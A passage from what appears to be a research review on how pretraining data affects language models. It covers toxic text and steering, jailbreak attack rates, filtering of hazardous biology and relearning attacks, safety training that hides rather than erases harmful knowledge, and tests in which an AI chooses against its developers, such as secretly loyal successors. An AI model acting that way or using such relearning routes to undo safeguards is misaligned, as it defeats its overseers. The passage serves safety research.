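| Parts copied from the donor | Share of the donor's gain |
|---|---|
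| First layer only | 14% |
| The six circuit heads only | 15% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and the six circuit heads | 79% |

The heads need the first layer because it adds the same signal at every position, and the previous-token heads use this signal to attend by position alone. Removing the signal lowered the main previous-token head's score from 0.99 to 0.03. Replacing the circuit in the donor with random weights left only 6% of its gain, so the rest of the model contributed little by itself.

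The copied weights made up 7.7% of the model and could have carried some knowledge of language along with the circuit, so Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand. They used measurements of the donor's behaviour on random tokens but none of its weights. After 30 million words, this model reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a model with random starting weights, so the ability to copy is enough to explain the head start at that point.

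In a longer run, the English donor's head start peaked at about 30%, then shrank rapidly between 15 million and 30 million words as the model with random starting weights formed its own induction heads. By 300 million words, it was about 1%, within the variation between seeds. The bracket donor now had lower perplexity than the English donor (32.2 compared with 32.9) and was ahead in all three seeds. Its advantage must come from something other than an inherited induction circuit, but the study did not identify what.

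These results come from one small architecture, and perplexity was the only measure of performance, but they show that the better of two corpora can depend on when they are compared. English looks much better than brackets as a first corpus at 10 million words, but slightly worse at 300 million.

### Early training with longer-lasting effects

Some early differences last longer. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, starting with 1.2 billion tokens selected to speed up the matching step that induction heads perform. A comparison model saw the same text in an ordinary order. The first model reached the comparison model's final validation score after 82 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the end.

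This difference in how well the models predict text does not imply that they use different algorithms. In smaller runs, both orders produced working copying circuits. The heads that ranked highest for the task changed while these circuits formed, but the function they performed stayed the same. The selected text may also have taught the model other things, so the lasting advantage might not come from the circuit.

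In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) found a lasting change in models' internal representations. They trained a model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final perplexity was 11.07, compared with 11.18 for a model trained only on the web text, and the two scored similarly on BLiMP, a grammar test. But the logic-trained model averaged 87.4% on 17 other tasks, such as reading comprehension and forming words, compared with 77.3% for the other model.

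The models' activations also differed, especially in the middle layers, and the logic-trained model concentrated its activations in fewer directions. It was also easier to compress, and with about a third of its weights removed, it performed as well as the intact model trained only on web text.

The gap on the 17 tasks may be somewhat exaggerated, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models first trained on symbolic data reached 80%, which would exclude any task that only the ordinary model had mastered. The measurements also describe the overall arrangement of the activations, not a particular algorithm, so the logic-trained model could still copy repeated text with ordinary induction heads. A stable induction mechanism is therefore weak evidence that early training text leaves the rest of a model unaffected.

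## Adding toxic text to the corpus

Induction heads form on almost any ordinary text because almost all text repeats itself. Insults and threats are spread less evenly across text, and developers often filter them out, hoping to make the model better behaved. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering makes toxic behaviour harder to remove later. They trained models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Adding 4chan text made the models more toxic before detoxification, but up to a point it also made them easier to detoxify, and their scores on capability tests barely changed.

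### Rare concepts and shared directions

The experiment grew out of a hypothesis about how models store concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's activations, but a layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. A language model needs to represent far more concepts than that, so some directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

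Steering is imprecise when the directions for different concepts overlap. If the directions for toxicity and medicine had a cosine of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also move them 8 units away from medicine. Li and colleagues suspected that a concept overlaps more with unrelated ones when it is rare in the corpus. If so, a model trained on text with the toxicity filtered out would have no distinct direction for toxicity, and steering it away from toxicity would damage its other abilities.

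They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Each v is a unit vector, and v and −v count as the same direction. If three directions in a plane are 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are 30 degrees apart and the third is 75 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of 0.26 and the other two 0.87. One concept can therefore become easier to isolate while others become harder. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)) or more.

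Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny transformer with four-dimensional activations. Its training text came from three sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own order. Each source produced four distinct sequences, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. At least one feature therefore had to have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The team made one source rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained models with ten random seeds on each version. The common sources' features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The rare source's features were more entangled, but the difference shrank as that source became more common.

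### Six mixtures of clean and toxic text

The main experiment used the one-billion-parameter OLMo architecture. The team trained every model on the same amount of text from C4, a filtered web corpus, and added 4chan text to make up 0% to 25% of the mixture, in steps of five percentage points. This raised the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The team trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

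Capability stayed close. On ordinary web text, the cross-entropy loss was 2.60 for the clean model and 2.62 for the model with 10% toxic text. To compare scores on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Li and colleagues used checkpoints that had seen equal numbers of tokens:

| Share of 4chan text | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2% |
| 5% | 31.5% |
| 10% | 32.1% |
| 15% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 32.8% |
| 25% | 31.4% |

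The average over eight other benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mixture. The rise in MMLU as the toxic share increased to 20% may be chance, since two DataDecide runs trained on the same recipe can easily differ by a point even on an average of ten benchmarks.

The models were matched on capability but not on behaviour, and an ordinary toxicity test was enough to tell them apart. Li and colleagues had the models continue prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about demographic groups, and used an automatic rater to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The clean model scored 41.4 and the 10% model 49.5. On a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts, the scores were 31.2 and 46.1. Someone choosing between the models on these scores would have picked the clean one, which turned out to be harder to detoxify.

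### Removing the toxicity

To reduce toxicity, Li and colleagues mainly used inference-time intervention, which steers the model by shifting the output of selected attention heads as it generates text. They steered 30 heads at three strengths. They also tried adding a written instruction to avoid toxic content. The table gives toxicity on ToxiGen and the loss on ordinary text, which rises if either method damages the model.

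| Treatment | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: loss | 10% model: toxicity | 10% model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weak steering is the fairest comparison because it raised the loss by 0.03 in both models. It lowered toxicity by 33 points in the 10% model and by 5 in the clean one. The weakly steered 10% model was also less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and had a much lower loss. The advantage was smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts, where weak steering brought toxicity to 20.1 in the 10% model and 24.8 in the clean one.

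More toxic text did not always help. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% and rose again with larger shares, although it stayed below the clean model's. Two kinds of post-training gave a similar curve on ToxiGen:

| Share of 4chan text | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
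| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

The fine-tuning effect is less than two points and could be noise. The preference-optimization effect is about 12 points, and it is larger on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the clean model scores 29.7 and the 10% model scores 13.0. This result matters because preference optimization is a standard part of post-training, whereas few developers steer attention heads in deployed models.

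The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Li and colleagues attacked the models with an algorithm that searches for text to make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. With 200 prompts, that 7.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

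### Whether frequent concepts get clearer representations

The proposed explanation is that more toxic text gives the model a clearer representation of toxicity, and that this makes toxicity easier to remove. To test whether the representation is clearer, Li and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 384 attention heads in both the clean model and the 25% model to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher in the 25% model (95% interval), and more of its heads reached high accuracy.

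A difference of about one point is small compared with a 20-point difference in steered toxicity. The average may understate the relevant difference, because steering acts on only 30 heads and the largest gains were among the most accurate heads. But the interval comes from comparing two particular models, so it doesn't show how much the average would vary between seeds. Although probe results were similar across the Pythia seeds, a one-point gap could still arise by chance.

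The probes also don't measure entanglement, since a probe can separate toxic from harmless text perfectly even if the toxicity direction overlaps with many others. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny transformer, so their conclusion that toxicity is less entangled in the larger models is an extrapolation.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that frequency shapes representations. It studies factual relations, such as the one between a musician and their instrument. Let **s** be a model's representation of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and **o** its final representation just before it writes "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers separate the two, but for some relations a single linear formula, **o** ≈ W**s** + b, approximates the computation well in nearly every case.

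The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit the representation of "Miles Davis" to try to make the model answer "guitar". A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work. They then counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared together in the training text, for eight checkpoints of two OLMo models and for the finished GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights.

This count correlated with the causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the object's, so how often the two appear together seems to matter most. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, this held whether the pairs reached the threshold early or late in training.

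A model can answer most questions about a relation correctly even when no single linear formula describes how it finds the answers. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining corpus.

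Merullo and colleagues used a model's internals to estimate how often words and names appeared in its pretraining corpus. They fitted a predictor on OLMo 7B and applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's answers and their probabilities. When they fitted on GPT-J and applied the result to OLMo, the gap was smaller, at 49% to 41%.

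These results make the first step of the explanation plausible, but they are only correlations across relations, since the study did not involve changing a relation's frequency and retraining the model. Common relations may be easier to represent for other reasons. The thresholds also don't carry over to toxicity, because they apply to links between two names and toxicity is a quality of whole passages.

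### Whether clearer representations are easier to steer

Some evidence supports the second step too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 concepts by how accessible they are to linear methods and found that the score predicted how strongly steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. However, scores from one model predicted steering in another nearly as well. The correlation therefore mostly reflects that some concepts are easier to steer than others in every model, and it is only weak evidence that the score can predict how steering the same concept differs between models trained on different corpora.

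*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed one model through training. Steering it towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through, and then the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger well before that, but it became steerable only as anger became more linearly separable in its activations. If the change is always this abrupt, a small improvement in the representation could have a large effect on steering, which is needed to explain the 4chan result.

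The direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations is usually not the best one for steering the model on that concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models. The range ran from the line between the average activations for two classes, such as true and false statements, to a direction adjusted for how widely each class spreads, which usually separates the classes better. They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the line between the averages than the best direction for probing was. A corpus that narrows the spread within each class could therefore improve probe accuracy without making the model easier to steer.

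Two details of the 4chan experiment also fit the explanation poorly. First, if toxicity is less entangled in the 10% model, strong steering should do less damage there, but it raised the loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 in the clean model. The same nominal strength may push one model harder than the other, a problem Sadeghi and Becker avoid by holding the side effect constant. Second, the probe result comes from the 25% model, while steering worked best at 10%. Without probe results for the mixtures in between, we cannot tell whether the representation peaks where steerability does.

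The extra text could matter for reasons other than toxicity. The 10% model trained on about a tenth more tokens than the clean one, and only the MMLU comparison corrects for this. 4chan has a distinctive style, with short posts and its own slang. The model may have learned to associate toxicity with that style, so that steering or a written instruction could remove both. The instruction lowered toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.1 to 24.8 in the 10% model and hardly at all in the clean one, which would fit this explanation as well as the original one. A model trained on C4 plus the same amount of polite forum text would help separate the two explanations.

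*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes such a control. Removing the toxic or hateful sentences from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, reduced the model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. This supports the less surprising part of the 4chan result, that toxic text worsens a model's behavior before any correction, but doesn't test whether toxic text makes the model easier to correct.

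### Other experiments with harmful text

Later experiments have tested the practical claim without repeating the 4chan design. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same safety training to several models with 1.7 billion weights, after which nearly all harmful requests failed on every model. After further training on harmless maths problems, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time on the model pretrained on unfiltered text and 43.8% of the time on the one pretrained only on the safest text.

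Some other additions to the corpus worked better than raw harmful text. Adding versions of the harmful passages that explained the danger lowered the success rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons brought it to 20.0%. A developer may therefore be able to teach a model what harmful text looks like without training it on the original passages.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when this safety material was added to the corpus. Some models were trained on it from the start, others only after 20% or 60% of training, and others never. Average benchmark scores stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%. The models never trained on it were the least safe before post-training. This agrees with the earlier result but is not an independent replication, because many of the same researchers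 worked on both studies.

In a test relevant to the 4chan explanation, probes separated safe from harmful text most easily in models that saw safety material from the start of training. Under ordinary sampling, however, the safest models were those that first saw it after 20% or 60% of training. The models that saw it from the start did best only with a decoding method that discards continuations likely to trigger a learned "harmful" tag. A clearer representation seems to help most when something, such as the decoding method, uses it. The amount of safety material also differed between the models, so timing may not be the only cause.

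Filtering does not always make a model harder to control. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a corpus, then trained the resulting models to refuse health questions but answer others. Removing individual medical tokens produced a model that refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. Removing whole documents produced a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

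Rathi and Radford suggest that toxicity differs from medicine because a model can recognise medical questions by their unfamiliar words. Toxic language mostly uses familiar words in hostile ways, so a model needs examples to learn to recognise it. Their probes partly support this. Models trained on filtered text could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as a model trained on unfiltered text, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also separates toxicity from hazardous scientific knowledge, which filtering seems to suppress more durably.

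## Filtering out hazardous biology and changing what the corpus says about AI

A model can write an insult without any particular fact, but answering a technical question about a virus usually requires facts found in only a small share of the corpus's documents. Removing those documents should therefore limit a model's knowledge more reliably than removing toxic text limits its behavior. *Deep Ignorance* tested this on biology relevant to biological weapons. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed how the corpus portrays AI systems, then measured how models behave when a prompt identifies them as an AI. Both experiments used models with 6.9 billion weights and the same unfiltered pretraining run as a baseline.

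### Removing hazardous biology

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have the same architecture as the largest Pythia models discussed so far, but trained on more text. They saw 500 billion tokens of web pages and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, half of it web pages and the rest mostly academic text and question-and-answer examples. The filter has up to two stages:

1. A blocklist contains 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on hazardous biology. Any document with at least two of these terms fails.
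2. A classifier, fine-tuned from a small model called ModernBERT, reads the documents that fail and restores those that it rates as harmless.

The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A weaker version added the classifier during midtraining and removed 4.96% of the documents at that stage. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

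In a test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The strong filter therefore probably removed a lot of harmless biology and medicine too. Nadkarni and colleagues warned about this problem with large removals, and it means the filtered corpus differs from the original in more than its hazardous content.

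### Whether the low scores reflect ignorance

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The answers are not dangerous in themselves, but they come from the same areas of biology as dangerous knowledge. The raw score is a poor measure of that knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models each scored above 50% when they saw the answer options without the questions.

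To deal with such shortcuts, the researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also ran a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Its choice is the answer to which it gives the highest probability, corrected for length. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter |
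|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazard-related biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% |

The average of the four general benchmarks fell by half a point, while the cloze score fell by 12 points, to the level of guessing.

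An unfamiliar question format doesn't explain the drop, because MMLU uses the same multiple-choice format and the models' scores there barely changed. The researchers also wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They evidently understood the questions and their vocabulary well enough to find the answers in a text, but didn't know the facts without it.

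The experiment has no repeated runs with different seeds, so chance variation is hard to judge. Three other combinations of strong and weak filtering give some indication. All four filtered models scored well below the unfiltered model, with 34% to 37% on the multiple-choice version and 24% to 27% on the cloze version. But their LAMBADA scores ranged from 47% to 54%, with no obvious connection to biology. A single benchmark can therefore move by seven points for unrelated reasons. That is almost as large as the 7.6-point drop on multiple choice, so the cloze result is more convincing.

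The filtered models still scored 35% on the multiple-choice version, clearly above guessing, although a survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes them as not acquiring the targeted knowledge. Some of the score above guessing may come from ordinary biology, and some from shortcuts that the researchers did not catch. An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* points to shortcuts. The researchers rewrote the hazardous papers to make them false and trained filtered models on them, expecting scores to fall, but scores often rose. False papers cannot teach the right answers, so the extra training probably made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary and better at guessing.

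### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Post-training can produce scores about as low as those of the filtered models. Circuit breaking, for example, takes a model that has learned the hazardous material, adds a small set of new weights, and trains them until the model's activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. Applied to the unfiltered model, this method produced a slightly lower multiple-choice score than the filtered models' and a slightly higher cloze score. An evaluator with only these scores would have no reason to think that only the circuit-broken model had learned the material.

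The researchers trained each model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its ability to answer the hazardous questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the articles did not contain the answers, the circuit-broken model must still have had them in its weights. This is the study's best evidence that filtering and circuit breaking leave a model in different internal states.

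When the prompt included abstracts containing hazardous facts, filtered models could use those facts, but circuit-broken models mostly could not. This also suggests that filtering keeps a model from learning the facts but not from using them, whereas circuit breaking leaves the facts in the model and interferes with their use. The two methods therefore work well together, and models with both were harder to attack than models with only one.

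When the researchers trained the models directly on hazardous text, the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with only post-training safeguards, though they gradually learned the material. Slow relearning would be expected if the knowledge had never formed, but it does not prove this. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that missing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

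A more direct approach is to look for suppressed material inside a model that refuses to use it. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) made pairs of models from the same starting point. Both models in each pair received the same safety training, but one had first trained on 1,000 examples of harmful answers. After safety training, both refused almost every harmful request in a standard test.

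The researchers then translated activations from the middle and later layers into the 20 words each most strongly suggested, and had a language model count the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. At all three model sizes, the models with the harmful history averaged more of these words. The largest average gap was 0.106 words per list of 20. When both models in a pair later trained on the same harmful examples, the one with the harmful history returned to harmful answers sooner.

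This supports the idea that safety training can hide earlier learning without erasing it. But the gap is small, and the training histories differ in fine-tuning, not in the pretraining corpus. The word counts also show only what the activations suggest, since Yang and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would change a model's answers.

### Filtering single tokens

Blocklists remove whole documents, so a page about farming is lost if it mentions two blocklisted viruses. Rathi and Radford, whose models learned to refuse health questions, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text. In the most effective version, they replaced every token that a classifier labelled as medical with a neutral marker and did not train the model to predict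 the hidden tokens.

The largest of these models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while its scores on science and other subjects outside biology did not noticeably change. Its answers to health questions were often fluent but wrong. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". It seems to lack the knowledge, because a model withholding an answer would more likely refuse or change the subject.

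The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, leaving the model on par with an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computation.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's representations of a chosen subject. The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But when training on medical text resumed, its error dropped almost immediately, and it caught up with an unfiltered model after about a thirteenth of the text that the token-filtered model needed. A model's score before further training can therefore be a misleading measure of how much it has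 to learn.

Their probes showed that filtered models recognised medical text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which is some of the closest evidence on what such ignorance looks like inside a model. The models appear not to have learned the distinctions within the subject. If they had, and something later in the model were blocking that knowledge, one would expect probes to find those distinctions in the activations.

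### Filtering proteins

A study of protein language models found a similar pattern. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in missing amino acids much as other language models learn to predict missing words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the corpus. They kept the architecture, number of training steps and token budget the same.

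Removing viral proteins from the training data changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size, but raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.4 in the model with 650 million weights. The damage was greater in larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

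When a protein folds, amino acids that are far apart in the chain can end up touching. The researchers also used a probe that can predict many of these contacts from a model's attention weights. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the pretraining corpus lowered the probe's precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on other proteins. Filtering the corpus therefore changed what the attention weights encode, mostly for viral proteins, as expected. The change was modest, which suggests that much of what a model learns about folding from other proteins also applies to viral ones.

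Later training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance with a modest amount of compute. Filtering can therefore leave a real gap in a model's knowledge that anyone with the missing data can easily fill.

Together, these studies make it likely that much of the filtered knowledge never formed. However, the evidence for the biology models is behavioural, and the internal measurements come from work on medicine and proteins. *Deep Ignorance* does not explain how ignorance appears in a model's mechanisms and leaves that question to future work. Its results also provide little evidence about filters meant to improve a corpus's general quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found such filters unnecessary for large models with enough training.

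### Changing what the corpus says about AI

Like toxicity, the way an AI system treats its developers is a behavioural tendency rather than a body of facts. The corpus contains many descriptions of this behaviour, from science fiction to research papers on how AI might go wrong. Tice and colleagues asked whether a model learns from these descriptions how an AI behaves and then behaves that way itself.

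They compared four corpora, each with 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining:

- The unfiltered corpus kept whatever the web says about AI.
- The filtered corpus left out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. This removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and repeated documents filled the gap.
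- The misalignment corpus added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts against its developers' wishes.
- The alignment corpus added about the same amount of text in which the AI makes the acceptable choice.

The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and film summaries. They were based on 2,671 test questions, with thousands of documents for each question.

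Each question describes a dilemma and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the action that serves the AI at the developers' expense. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook on AI safety, had no matching documents in any corpus.

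All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference optimization. The last column of the table gives scores after post-training, with a prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Corpus | Before post-training, matched questions | Before post-training, textbook questions | After post-training, matched questions |
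|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment text added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Alignment text added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding aligned examples lowered the score from 45% to 9%, much more than removing discussion of AI did. On the textbook questions, the score fell from 40% to 6%, which shows that the model had not just memorised answers. Misaligned examples had a weaker effect, and none on the textbook questions, but the same kind of text had a much larger effect when it came only late in training.

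Most of the benefit survived post-training. The gap between the unfiltered and alignment models was about 36 points before post-training and 22 to 29 points afterwards, depending on the prompt. Unexpectedly, the misalignment model ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues compare this to the 4chan experiment, in which early exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to remove. Each corpus had only one training run, so the result could also be chance.

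The size of the benefit depends on a rather weak baseline. OLMo 2 7B, a public model of similar size, scored 8% with the same prompt and without this kind of pretraining. Its developers used different data and post-training, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a model can score low without a special corpus.

### Whether the alignment models are otherwise the same

After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven capability benchmarks, the filtered model 48% and the alignment model 45%. Tice and colleagues describe the drop as minor. But the four-point gap between the unfiltered and alignment models is larger than the gaps of about a point that chance easily produces between DataDecide runs of the same recipe. Although the DataDecide models were smaller and were tested on different benchmarks, the unfiltered and alignment models can't safely be treated as having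 matched scores.

Some of the losses were large. The alignment model scored 74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 85% for the unfiltered model. On PIQA it scored 55%, compared with 66%. The content of the added documents may not be the reason, because the misalignment model also did badly on PIQA, at 54%. A model trained on the filtered corpus plus the aligned documents scored 84% on ARC-Easy and 66% on PIQA, but only 24% on a mathematics test where the unfiltered model scored 35%. Because the losses appear on different tests for different models, they look at least partly like variation between runs. Repeated runs would show whether they are, but the researchers lacked the resources to do them.

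### What the model may have learned

Tice and colleagues explain their results as a self-fulfilling prediction. A model learns to predict how characters, including AI systems, behave. If a prompt then identifies the model as an AI, the model predicts what an AI would do and behaves that way. On this account, the added documents changed the model's predictions about how AIs behave.

The scores after post-training partly support the explanation that a model behaves badly because it expects AIs to behave badly. If that is right, reminding the model that it is an AI should make it behave worse. On the textbook questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 29% of the time when the prompt contained only instructions on how to answer, and 39% when it added "You are an AI assistant." The filtered model, which had read little about AI, went from 25% to 26%. The misalignment model fits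 the explanation less well, because it stayed at 19% although it had read more about misbehaving AIs than any of the others.

A simpler explanation is that the aligned documents resembled the test. They described AI systems in the same kinds of situation, choosing the same kinds of action and explaining why the alternative was wrong. The model may have learned which answer goes with which dilemma without changing its general concept of an AI. The textbook questions rule out memorisation, but they cover similar themes, and the same language model wrote them in the same two-option format.

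For comparison, Tice and colleagues added two other sets of stories during midtraining, one about kind and trustworthy AI characters and the other about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both worked much less well than the documents built around the test questions. If general expectations about AI were enough, stories about good AIs should have helped more. The researchers suggest that the stories helped less because fiction spends most of its words on plot and scenery, but they accept that the main reason may be the other documents' similarity to the test.

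Two other results suggest the effect is narrow. Scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness, hardly differed between the models. Alignment pretraining also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples begins to behave badly in general. A deep change in how the model expects an AI to behave might have given some protection against this.

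Position bias could also account for part of the original gap. Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias of the group, so its 45% is not good evidence that it favours misaligned actions on nearly half of the questions. Some of the fall to 9% may be because the model with the lower score had learned to respond to the content of the options.

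No internal measurement yet supports either explanation. Tice and colleagues tested only the models' behaviour, but they released the models so that others could probe, steer and compare them. A useful first test would be to ask the models what a human employee would do in the same dilemmas. If the aligned documents changed only what a model expects of AIs, its answers about people should stay roughly the same. A researcher could then look for a direction in the activations that represents "an AI" and test whether ablating it removes the difference between the models.

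### General benchmarks and targeted tests

The general benchmarks reflected little of what changed in either experiment. Filtering biology changed their average by half a point, while the score on the cloze test of hazard-related biology fell by 12 points. Adding aligned examples changed the average by about 4 points, while the misalignment score changed by more than 20, even after post-training. Someone choosing by general ability would have considered the two biology models interchangeable and picked the unfiltered model over the aligned one.

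The targeted tests worked because the researchers knew what they had altered. The blocklist came from the same collection of papers as many of the WMDP-Bio questions, and the synthetic documents came from the misalignment questions themselves. Tests aimed at something slightly different, such as the Big Five, were much less informative. A developer comparing two ordinary web corpora has no such list of changes and would have to guess which of many possible tests to run.

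## The last 500 million tokens before instruction tuning

The models that Tice and colleagues trained on different text about AI already differed on a targeted test before post-training began. By contrast, the models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) refused harmful requests about equally often after fine-tuning. When they all then went through the same further training, a model whose last training text before fine-tuning was about safety kept more of its refusal behaviour than one whose last text was ordinary web text. Of the controlled experiments on pretraining text, this one comes closest to showing a hidden difference between models that behave alike.

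### Six endings to one pretraining run

All the models start from the same early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The checkpoint was trained on about 49 billion of the roughly 4 trillion tokens in the full run. Each of six branches then trains on 500 million tokens from a single source, which adds about 1% to the checkpoint's training data.

| Branch | Text in the last 500 million tokens | Passes through the text |
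|---|---|---|
| Web | FineWeb-Edu, web pages filtered for educational content | Less than one |
| DCLM | Web pages chosen by a different quality filter | Less than one |
| Normative | Rules for AI behaviour, writing on alignment, feedback on responses, surveys of users' values | 1.26 |
| Safety | Harmful scenarios with unsafe draft responses and critiques or revisions | 2.3 |
| Maths | Mathematical web pages | 1.14 |
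| Synthetic | Machine-written educational text | Less than one |

Every branch then goes through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. Some of these examples teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so the branches learn to refuse mainly at this stage and from identical data.

### How closely the branches match

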